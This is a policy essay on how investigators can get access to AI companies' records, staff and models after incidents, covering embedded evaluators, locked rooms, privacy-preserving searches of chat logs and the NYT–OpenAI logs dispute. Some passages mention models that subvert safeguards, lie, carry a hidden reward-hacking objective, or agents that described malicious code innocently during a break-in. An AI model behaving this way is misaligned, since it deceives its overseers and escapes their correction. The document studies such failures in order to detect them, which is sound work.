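The companies began to offer embedded access on a larger scale in the autumn of 2026. On 18 September Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture, a large consulting firm, would work inside the company. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. It will test models, deliberately attack them to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and check their safeguards. Anthropic says embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's and can watch models develop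 during training, follow release decisions, speak directly to staff and report incidents.

Anthropic pays Accenture for this work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. The two firms expect to invest at least $1 billion each in this field over five years. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a finding that a popular model is unsafe could hurt the rest of its business. But its annual revenue is tens of billions of dollars, so it needs Anthropic's fees less than a small auditor would.

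METR has deeper access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on its equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it also decides which passages fall into those categories.

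METR's first major assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, mostly before the announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

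Embedded evaluators could be very useful after an incident because they already have accounts, know the systems and can ask for a copy of a log before anyone deletes it. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors carry out extra reviews after serious incidents, and an embedded team could start one the same day. However, after sharing an office with a company's staff for months, evaluators may start to see events as the staff do. Anthropic compares its evaluators to resident bank examiners, but bank examiners have legal authority and a bank cannot ask them to leave.

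### OpenAI's four assessors

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators the same kind of employee-level access. The company announced its first agreements, with four organisations, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms.

- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive or work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert safeguards, whether demanding tests can provoke them to do it, whether they have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would give them away. In the first stage it can reach selected released and unreleased models, relevant training data, monitoring systems and some researchers. It will publish two reports.
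- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, in which a model learned by trial and reward. It can query versions of the model saved during that run, read records of its attempts at tasks and see what the monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that scope. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
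- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and read their raw chain of thought, along with a large number of past transcripts.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

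Under the terms OpenAI announced, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing, devices and workspace, and OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. Transluce can appeal disagreements to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. METR has also received access and tokens from OpenAI and several other AI companies.

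The strongest criticism is that these terms fall short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects to the narrow scopes and says only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

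OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Even so, the critics are right that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to that of an employee. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a start and accepts that it may satisfy the White House Accord, but considers it a retreat from the pledge.

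None of the four agreements is for an incident investigation, and some of the terms would seriously weaken one. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If the same rule had applied to METR in August, METR could have said very little about the Hugging Face break-in, because nearly all the agents involved ran on an unreleased model. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. An employee may be the only source for the fact that a manager ignored a warning, and Apollo could then publish it only if OpenAI confirmed it.

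METR's access to a training run is more promising, because the August inquiry could not examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training. But the agreement covers one run, so it would help explain the break-in only if that run produced the research model or a similar model that learned the same behaviour.

Investigators should copy one of Transluce's terms so that a company can't refuse access unnoticed. Transluce can ask OpenAI for more access during the project, and it will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

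### Locked rooms for code and training data

Courts have long used locked rooms in disputes over software. The federal court for northern California publishes a fairly typical model order for patent cases. The owner puts its source code on a secured computer that sits in a secured room and has no connection to the internet or other machines. The other side's lawyers and experts can read and search the code there but cannot copy it to a device. They can request printouts of limited passages needed for a court filing or an expert report, and they must keep a record of everyone who has inspected the code.

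The owner may watch the visitors only to make sure they do not copy, record or transmit the code. An AI company could accept the same limit. It needs to know whether someone is photographing a screen, but not which files they opened or what they wrote in their notes. The model order also limits how people use what they remember. Those who have seen the other side's technical secrets may not help draft patents in the same field until two years after the case ends. An investigator who has seen an AI company's training methods could similarly agree not to work for a competitor for a fixed period.

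Lawyers in copyright suits have adapted this method to training data. In 2024, authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company that their representatives could inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer without internet access. The representatives had to leave their phones and cameras outside.

The New York Times and other publishers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 their lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased work from one of these machines after the publishers' side had spent more than 150 hours searching. OpenAI recovered much of it, but not the folder structure and some of the file names, so the publishers could not use the recovered files to show where OpenAI had used their articles. The publishers saw no reason to think the deletion was intentional,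 and OpenAI said it resulted from a settings change they had requested. Investigators should back up their notes and interim results where the company cannot alter them, even if the backup has to be an encrypted copy held by the court.

A locked room works well for reviewing a few thousand pages of code or policy documents, but poorly for studying the behaviour of hundreds of agents. If METR's roughly 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than thirty years to finish them. METR used AI agents instead, which needed far more computing than one offline machine can provide.

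### Answers on request and copies in confidence

Asking the company's own staff for answers is the easiest arrangement to set up. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports in 2025, METR drew on non-public evidence from existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with important employees. METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on this evidence.

Having the company's staff search its records for the investigators can be enough when both sides want to know the same thing. When the company may be at fault, its staff have a reason to interpret each question narrowly, and even honest staff can search the wrong database. The investigators can reduce these risks by writing the exact query and asking for the full result, the number of records searched and a signed statement from whoever ran it. They can also ask a question they already know the answer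 to. If the victim's logs show 14 stolen passwords and the company's search finds two, the investigators know that the search missed some.

Copies give investigators much more freedom, since they can reread a document, show it to a colleague who has signed the same agreement and test a new theory without telling the company. The UK House of Commons committee on business and science has been trying to obtain a copy of METR's unredacted report on Anthropic. Anthropic refused its first request because publication could help other AI developers move faster. In a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

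Byrne, who chairs the committee, argues that a reason not to publish a report is not necessarily a reason not to share it confidentially. That is a good argument, but he does not say in his letter who would read the report or how the committee would store it. If Anthropic is worried about a leak, it could let the committee's members read the report in a locked room at its London office.

Copies are risky because the company has to rely on somebody else's security. Researchers accidentally published UK Biobank records online, for example. Careful organisations can be targets too. METR spent more on security after two incidents earlier in the year, both of which it called near misses. Copies are therefore most suitable for documents that would cause limited harm if stolen, and least suitable for model weights.

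### How much difference deeper access makes

Companies resist deeper access, so investigators need to know how much it would improve their findings. Goyal and colleagues tested this by training small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They varied how much of the model the probe could access, how many queries it could use as data, and how large it was, as a measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, a probe could use only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores behind the answer and then the hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between the input and the output. The researchers ran each combination 64 times.

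The first task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. The researchers trained 1,650 small models on invented data, and the probes estimated each model's fairness gap:

fairness gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Larger probes reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. Seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs can estimate it without looking inside.

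The second task was to catch a cheating developer, and Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small models for it. The probe received a query and the model's supposed response, but the developer sometimes substituted the response to a different query. They measured how often a probe would rate a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than an honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

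Probes given only the final prediction scored about 0.5, regardless of the number of queries. On average, access to the numerical value behind the prediction raised the score by 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, but only for probes given more than the prediction.

An investigator who relies on code-to-data access or on company staff faces a limitation similar to that of those weaker probes. If the company replaces an awkward result with a plausible one, asking for more results of the same kind may not expose the substitution. Examining the model's hidden layers helps because a developer would find it harder to fake many layers of calculation than a single answer.

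The third task tested whether probes could detect lying in four existing language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up their weights. In the main test, the models received instructions either to deceive or to be truthful. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the probes' score by an average of 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probes scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer.

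The probes did much worse on kinds of lie absent from their training data. With the most data and the deepest access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, in which a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, two of the models' probes scored slightly below 0.5. More access sometimes lowered the score, possibly because the probes had fit the details of one kind of lie too closely.

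None of these tasks was an incident investigation. The probes were trained on thousands of examples with known answers, whereas an investigator has one event and no known answer. The experiments also left out interviews, internal documents and deployment logs. In the Hugging Face inquiry, METR became more confident mainly because OpenAI gave it a larger set of transcripts, even though METR still could not query the main model. Goyal and colleagues give good reason to match access to the question, but an investigator cannot use their figures to determine how much access a particular incident requires.

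In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automatic scoring used to train such models, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model queries, failed.

This result supports giving investigators deep access when they need to know why a model behaved as it did. But only one team worked without the weights and training data, and a different team might have succeeded. The three successful teams had both, so the result also doesn't show whether either one alone would have been enough. That matters because a company may be more willing to let investigators search its training data in a locked room than to give them its weights.

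### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system, while those at the higher levels rely less on the company's claims and examine the whole organisation. An audit at the top level, AAL-4, could rule out significant deception by the company.

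The paper describes AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommends it as a starting point for advanced AI in general. It recommends AAL-2, which involves access to more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

The levels are for audits of a company's safety and security, but an incident report could use the same idea. METR's August inquiry would probably rate close to AAL-1 overall, because the scope was narrow and METR had to take OpenAI's word for the research model's purpose. METR's test of whether the transcripts were complete relied much less on trust. A single label would hide that difference, so investigators should say how much each main finding depends on the company's word.

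The access arrangement limits how confident investigators can be in their findings. If company staff run every query, the investigators cannot rule out deception, however good their questions are. Embedded evaluators can do better because they can compare databases, documents and what people say, but they can still miss a system that nobody has told them about.

### A neutral facility for regulators

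A regulator could avoid some of these problems by using a trusted research environment that neither it nor the company controls. The company would have to deposit its records there for investigators to analyse, and it could not see their queries or end the work by cancelling a login. If an incident involved several companies, investigators could compare each company's logs in one place. A second team could later repeat the analysis on the same files. Small regulators could share the facility instead of each building their own.

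The company would still select what to deposit in the facility unless the law gave someone the power to check. Investigators would still need the tests for missing records that METR used. They would also need to interview staff outside the facility.

There are two good objections to the facility. The first is that criminals and foreign intelligence services would have an obvious reason to attack a building that held the weights of several leading models. One successful attack would give them what they would otherwise have to steal from each company separately. The companies spend heavily on protecting their weights, and a new public body would struggle to match the security of all of them.

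The other objection is the cost of running the largest models. They need clusters of expensive processors, and some companies' software is designed for particular chips. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia. A facility with different equipment might have to adapt the software, which could slightly change the model's behaviour. Investigators of an AI agent also need the software around the model. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that this software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, and that testing complete agents is still expensive. Recreating the conditions of the Hugging Face break-in would require computing power on a similar scale to OpenAI's.

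These objections are convincing against a facility that stores and runs every model, but much weaker against one that stores only records. At an average of a million tokens each, the 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face inquiry would take up about five gigabytes and cost almost nothing to store, although investigators would still need computing to analyse them. The files could contain passwords and attack methods, so the facility would need strong security, but a thief could not use them to run the company's model. The weights could stay with the company, and investigators could test the model over a supervised connection or inside a hardware enclave.

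Regulators should probably start with a facility of this smaller kind. They would still have to decide who pays for it and who may enter. Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American public companies. This body could accredit investigators and remove those who break the rules. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent. Any public money could also help pay for a shared facility that the companies do not run.

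### Matching the arrangement to the investigator

A regulator with legal powers should demand copies of the logs, transcripts and documents, because it may have to defend its findings in court against the company and needs evidence that the company can no longer change. It should keep the copies in a neutral facility if one exists. It should test the model under supervision on the company's own systems, because a leak of the weights would do more harm than most investigations could justify. For the most sensitive documents, a locked room is a reasonable substitute until a neutral facility exists, and it also suits court experts.

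A contracted auditor should usually work inside the company. Because the company has invited the auditor in, the auditor can negotiate for interviews, training records and the model itself, which help to explain why an incident happened. The main danger is that the company steers the work, so the auditor should publish every request the company refuses and also use some evidence from outside the company, such as the victim's logs. If the company offers only answers from its staff, the auditor should describe the result as a review of the company's account, not an investigation.

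Academics will usually do best with code-to-data access or a trusted research environment. A company can admit a few embedded evaluators but not hundreds of university researchers, and many academic questions concern patterns across large numbers of conversations or agent runs. The fairness experiment suggests that more data and computing can make up for a lack of access on such questions. Academics who want to know why one model behaved as it did will often need its weights or training data, and they may have to join a regulator's or auditor's team to get them. They should confirm beforehand that they will be free to publish.

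## Searching users' conversations without reading them all

Investigators of a chatbot failure may have to find a few relevant conversations among millions, whichever access arrangement they use. If the failure harmed a known user, they can start with that person's account. But they will often also want to know how many other people got the same kind of reply, which requires searching the conversations of people unconnected to the case.

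### Why removing names is not enough

Personal details are harder to remove from a conversation than from a table, where the custodian knows which column holds the date of birth and can delete it or replace it with an age band. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dispute at work may mention their job, their town, a rare illness and their child's school within an hour. Software that removes names, addresses and phone numbers will leave most of this in. Each detail fits many people, but together they may identify the user. Users also write about relatives, patients and colleagues, who never agreed to have their information shared.

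In August 2006 the internet company AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names. Two New York Times reporters identified one of the users from her searches. Back then, identifying someone this way took a reporter's time and ingenuity, which protected most people.

Language models have made it much easier to identify people from text that doesn't name them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) used widely available models with web search to try to identify participants in interviews that Anthropic had published without names. Li linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published work, which in some cases pointed to a single person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments, in which language models tried to match people's accounts across websites, or two halves of one person's posting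 history, from the text alone. In the best result, the models correctly matched 68 per cent of the users, and 90 per cent of the matches they proposed were right. When held to the same 90 per cent accuracy, the best method without a language model matched almost nobody.

These percentages don't apply directly to chat logs. Scientists are easy to identify because they publish descriptions of their own work, and the account-matching experiments needed a second body of text to compare with the first. Someone who asked a chatbot a single cooking question probably can't be identified. But conversations relevant to an incident tend to be long and personal, and the press may already have reported details that help identify the user.

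Researchers are working on defences against re-identification. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) is about anonymizing text so that AI agents can't identify the people in it, and *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies such agents when they can search the web. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* (2025) addresses a simpler danger, that somebody could find the original document by searching for a distinctive phrase. Rewording the phrase would help, but an investigator may need the chatbot's exact words. It is safer to treat de-identified conversations as confidential and keep them in a controlled environment.

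### Narrowing, sampling and removing identifiers

The surest way to protect users unconnected to the incident is never to retrieve their conversations. Investigators can usually limit the search to the weeks when a particular model version was live. If they suspect that an update caused the failure, they can also search an equal period before it for comparison. A company can often filter by date without opening any conversations. OpenAI (2025) told a court that it compresses older ChatGPT conversations for storage, after which only limited metadata, such as the date, is searchable.

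Searching only a short time period can leave out earlier conversations that explain later ones. Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT lasted for months, and an investigator who saw only the last week would miss how they had changed. It makes sense to include the full history of the account at the centre of the case and limit the time period only for other users.

Sampling reduces the number of strangers further, but it works badly for rare failures. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 shows the failure. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains at least one case is:

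1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one case of a failure that affects one conversation in 100,000, a random sample has to contain about 300,000 conversations. The same rule of three applied to METR's tracing of agent messages. The investigators should expect a sample of that size to contain only about three cases, which they still have to find. If they find none, and can be sure they overlooked none, the failure probably affects fewer than one conversation in 100,000. In a set of 20 million, that could still mean nearly 200 people.

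Investigators should sample whole accounts if the harm builds up over many conversations. A random sample of single conversations would break up each person's history and hide gradual changes.

The next step is to remove identifiers from the remaining conversations. The software should give each person a label, such as "Person A", and use it throughout, so that a reader can tell when conversations in March and April mention the same person. This can take weeks for a large set. In August 2025 an OpenAI engineer estimated that de-identifying 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks, with one engineer spending a fifth of their time on it. In November OpenAI told the court that the work would not be finished until the end of that month.

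### What filters do to 20 million conversations

Suppose the investigators have 20 million conversations, and that one in 100,000 of them, 200 in total, shows the failure. They use an AI model as a filter, and it catches 90 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It would return 180 real cases and about 200,000 false ones, so someone who read everything it flagged would read more than 1,100 conversations for each real case.

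Running a second filter only on what the first one flagged makes a big difference. The table's figures apply if the filters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently of each other.

| Stage | Real cases left | Strangers' conversations left | Share that are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 200 | 19,999,800 | 1 in 100,000 |
| After one filter | 180 | About 200,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
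| After two filters | 162 | About 2,000 | 1 in 13 |
| After three filters | 146 | About 20 | 7 in 8 |

The second filter excludes the conversations of about 198,000 uninvolved people, along with 18 real cases, which is a reasonable tradeoff for most purposes. The third excludes the conversations of nearly 2,000 more uninvolved people and another 16 real cases, which is harder to justify if each case might reveal something new.

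In practice, filters tend to make the same mistakes. If the investigators are looking for replies that encouraged self-harm, both filters may wrongly flag a novelist's dark scene or a nurse's question about overdoses. If the second filter keeps 20 per cent of the first one's false alarms instead of 1 per cent, people will have to read 40,000 conversations, not 2,000. Giving the filters different questions helps. One could look for signs that the user was in danger, and the other could judge only whether the chatbot's reply made things worse.

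Filtering conversations first by the company's existing safety scores would hide the worst cases if the safety filter was part of the failure, as the lawsuit over Raine's death suggests it was.

Missed cases are difficult to find afterwards. The first filter rejects about 19.8 million conversations, of which only 20 are real cases. An investigator would have to read nearly 3 million of them for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. It is much easier to plant invented examples before filtering, as investigators can with agent transcripts, although real cases may be harder to recognise than invented ones. If the two filters together catch 81 per cent of the planted examples, and readers confirm 162 real cases, the best estimate of the true number is 162 ÷ 0.81, or 200.

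Investigators who only want to know how common the failure is can combine sampling with filtering. A random tenth of the conversations would contain about 20 cases. Two filters would return about 16 of them, along with roughly 200 unrelated conversations. From 16 confirmed cases, the investigators could estimate that the full set contains between 110 and 320. That estimate is imprecise, but they could use it to tell a rare fault from a common one, and people would read a tenth as many private conversations.

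### Reading the remainder and asking for consent

After two filters, reviewers have about 2,160 conversations to read. At ten minutes each, that is 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers should read inside the controlled environment. They can start with the flagged passage and its immediate context, and open the rest of the conversation only if the passage seems to show the failure. Two reviewers should read some of the same conversations independently, since they may disagree about what counts as the failure. The system should record which conversations each reviewer opened.

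The team needs to agree beforehand what readers will do if they recognise someone, or if a user seems to be in immediate danger. The second is likely in a search for conversations about self-harm. Readers can't send help themselves because the software has removed every name, so they will need someone at the company who can reconnect a conversation with its account.

When investigators don't know in advance which users are involved, they can ask for consent only after a search has identified them. If the victim is already known, investigators should ask for consent at the start, and they may not need a large search. The company should normally make the first contact with other users, so that investigators do not learn the names of people who refuse. It has to word the message carefully, because an email about "your conversations on suicide" could reach a shared family inbox.

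Users can consent to share their own words, but they can't consent for a sister or employer they wrote about, so investigators still need to protect those details. Users who consent may also differ from those who refuse, so their conversations are good evidence of what happened to them but not of how often it happened. Investigators should use the filtered sample to estimate frequency.

Investigators may eventually need a user's consent to read their conversations. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), OpenAI said it planned to offer encryption that would make ChatGPT messages unreadable even to OpenAI. This would protect users very well, but an investigator would then need the user's device or password.

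### The New York Times and the ChatGPT logs

The biggest public dispute over chat logs involves almost the same numbers as the worked example. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over their use of its articles, and other news publishers joined in. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT had reproduced their work. According to OpenAI, the publishers estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of conversations were likely to be relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 out of 20 million.

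The dispute began in January 2025, when the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting its logs. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' content. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to keep, from then on, all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions and many business customers who used the API, and it included conversations that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI called this an overreach that weakened privacy protections. The ongoing duty ended on 26 September 2025, with some exceptions, under an agreement between the parties. The judge approved the agreement two weeks later in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation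 Order* (2025).

Meanwhile, the parties were negotiating the size of a sample of conversations. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion in May 2025, later asked for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, dating from December 2022 to November 2024. In October they asked OpenAI to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI said it had only meant to search the sample and hand over the relevant conversations. The publishers said it had gone back on its word.

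OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the conversations were irrelevant to the case. It argued that removing identifiers did not make the conversations anonymous, as the Times's own reporters had shown in the AOL episode. It offered to run targeted searches or to provide general data on how people had used ChatGPT. The publishers refused to negotiate search terms because the terms would reveal their lawyers' thinking. The News Plaintiffs (2025) called the privacy concern "a pretext" in a letter to the judge.

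Judge Wang ordered OpenAI in November to produce all 20 million conversations. She thought de-identification and the existing protective order protected users enough, and cited a case in which Anthropic had produced five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered them. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his view that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the documents.

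OpenAI had relied on an earlier decision that protected people whose phone calls the government had wiretapped. Judge Stein found the privacy interest weaker here, because users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily and OpenAI kept them in the normal course of business. He also said OpenAI had cited no case that required a court to choose the least burdensome form of disclosure. His reasoning explains why OpenAI may hold the conversations, but it is less convincing about who else should read them, since someone who tells a chatbot about a divorce has not chosen to tell a newspaper's lawyers.

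OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say it still hid many of their own names and web addresses, which they needed for their searches. Incident investigators could face the same problem if a tool removed the name of a drug or a crisis line. They should test the redaction software on a few hundred conversations before the company runs it on millions.

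In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

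On 9 July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI. In their motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not readily search its logs, although by June 2023 it had assembled and de-identified 78 million conversations and had tools to search them. They also say that OpenAI let over a million of the conversations chosen for the sample disappear while the preservation order was in force, and replaced 731,402 more because of a processing error. They put the total at about 10 per cent of the sample, although the two figures add up to nearer 9 per cent. They want the judge to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT substantially reproduced their work.

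OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*. In August it told the court that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history" and avoid having to prove their case (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). In May it had told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available to inspect since April 2025. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* says the company complied with the order to produce the 20 million conversations and set up controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant ones. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main copyright questions without a trial (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*,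 2026).

OpenAI was right that the publishers did not need to read millions of irrelevant conversations. The publishers also had good reason not to let their opponent choose and run the searches, even if the judge rejects their entire motion. A neutral operator could have addressed both concerns by running the publishers' confidential search terms on the de-identified logs and showing them only the matches. Incident investigators should propose a similar arrangement early, because few of them could afford a court fight. By July the Times had spent more than $28 million on lawsuits against AI companies (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*).

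### Summaries of conversations in groups

AI companies also want to know what people use their chatbots for without having employees read the conversations. Anthropic described a system for this in *Clio* (2024). A language model first describes a chosen feature of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software then converts each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups similar descriptions. Another model writes a title and summary for each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad subjects like writing assistance to narrow ones like dark comedy.

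To further protect users' privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. An AI auditor then rates each remaining summary from 1 (contains direct identifiers) to 5 (contains only general details).

These protections are sensible, but none has a mathematical guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) presents an attack that extracts private information from such summaries. For instance, a minimum group size offers little protection if an attacker can fill a group with invented conversations that resemble the victim's. *CanaryBench* (2026) tests for leaks by planting made-up secrets in conversations and checking whether they appear in the summaries. An investigator could ask a company to run this kind of test before trusting its system.

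*Urania* (2025) offers a stronger form of protection called differential privacy. The system adds carefully measured randomness, so that its output would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. In the simplest version, for any possible output:

probability with the record ≤ e^ε × probability without it

The number ε (epsilon) sets how strong the privacy protection is, and a smaller value protects people better. Urania writes its summaries from keywords that several conversations share, which keeps out details that only one person mentioned.

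The same guarantee prevents investigators from using such a system to prove that a particular conversation took place. If ε is 1 and a summary would have appeared 1 per cent of the time without the conversation, it can appear at most 2.7 per cent of the time with it. An investigator who sees the summary therefore learns very little about whether the conversation happened.

Clio provides no such guarantee, but it would usually hide a single incident too, because it discards small groups. Even 200 cases among 20 million conversations could be missed if the system grouped conversations by subject. With 4,000 groups of 5,000 conversations each, there would be an average of one case for every 20 groups, so the summaries would probably not mention any of them.

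Investigators could ask the company to group conversations by the failure itself, such as whether the chatbot discouraged someone from seeking help. But the model that labels the conversations would then be doing the same job as the filter in the worked example, and would make the same kind of errors. If it wrongly labelled 1 per cent of ordinary conversations as failures, it would produce a group of about 200,000 conversations, of which fewer than one in a thousand would be real cases. The summary might present a very rare problem as widespread, and nobody would find out without reading some of the conversations.

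Grouped summaries are more useful for finding patterns that don't show up in any single conversation. Anthropic used Clio to discover a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce spam for search engines. After an incident, investigators could compare summaries from before and after a model update to see which subjects had changed, then apply their filters to those subjects. They could also check a company's claim that a failure was isolated. But someone has to read the conversation to find out what a chatbot told one person and how it responded when that person's messages became more desperate.

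## Examining a model without taking a copy of it

A search of users' conversations can show what a chatbot said and how often, but investigators usually have to run the model or look inside it to find out why. Companies rarely let model weights leave their own systems, so investigators need ways to test a model they cannot copy.

### What running the model can show

Investigators can repeat the events that led to the harm to see whether the model does the same thing again, but changing one condition at a time is often more informative. In the Raine case, they could send the final messages twice, once after the full history and once in a new conversation. If the dangerous replies appeared only after the full history, that would support the allegation that OpenAI's tests with isolated prompts had missed the danger. Investigators could also turn off the memory feature or test the version of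 the model that was live before an update. Experiments like these were impossible after the Hugging Face break-in because OpenAI had shut down the main model.

Investigators may also want to see the activity in the model's hidden layers, where probes can detect signs of some kinds of lying. Seeing this activity might help explain why an agent gave malicious code an innocent description.

Investigators can learn very little from a single run. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model always picks the most likely next token. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, explains that the results depend on details such as how many requests the computer processes together, and that one changed token can alter the rest of the reply. By the rule of three, investigators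 need about 60 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful reply that the model gives one time in twenty.

### Establishing which model was involved

These experiments can mislead investigators if the company supplies the wrong model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several ways a hosted service can differ from the advertised one. The provider may switch to a smaller model when demand is high, store the weights at lower precision, drop earlier parts of a conversation, change the hidden system prompt or reduce reasoning. Customers cannot reliably detect such changes from the text they receive if the provider makes them only occasionally. An honest company could also supply the wrong model by mistake, especially if it has updated the model several times since the incident.

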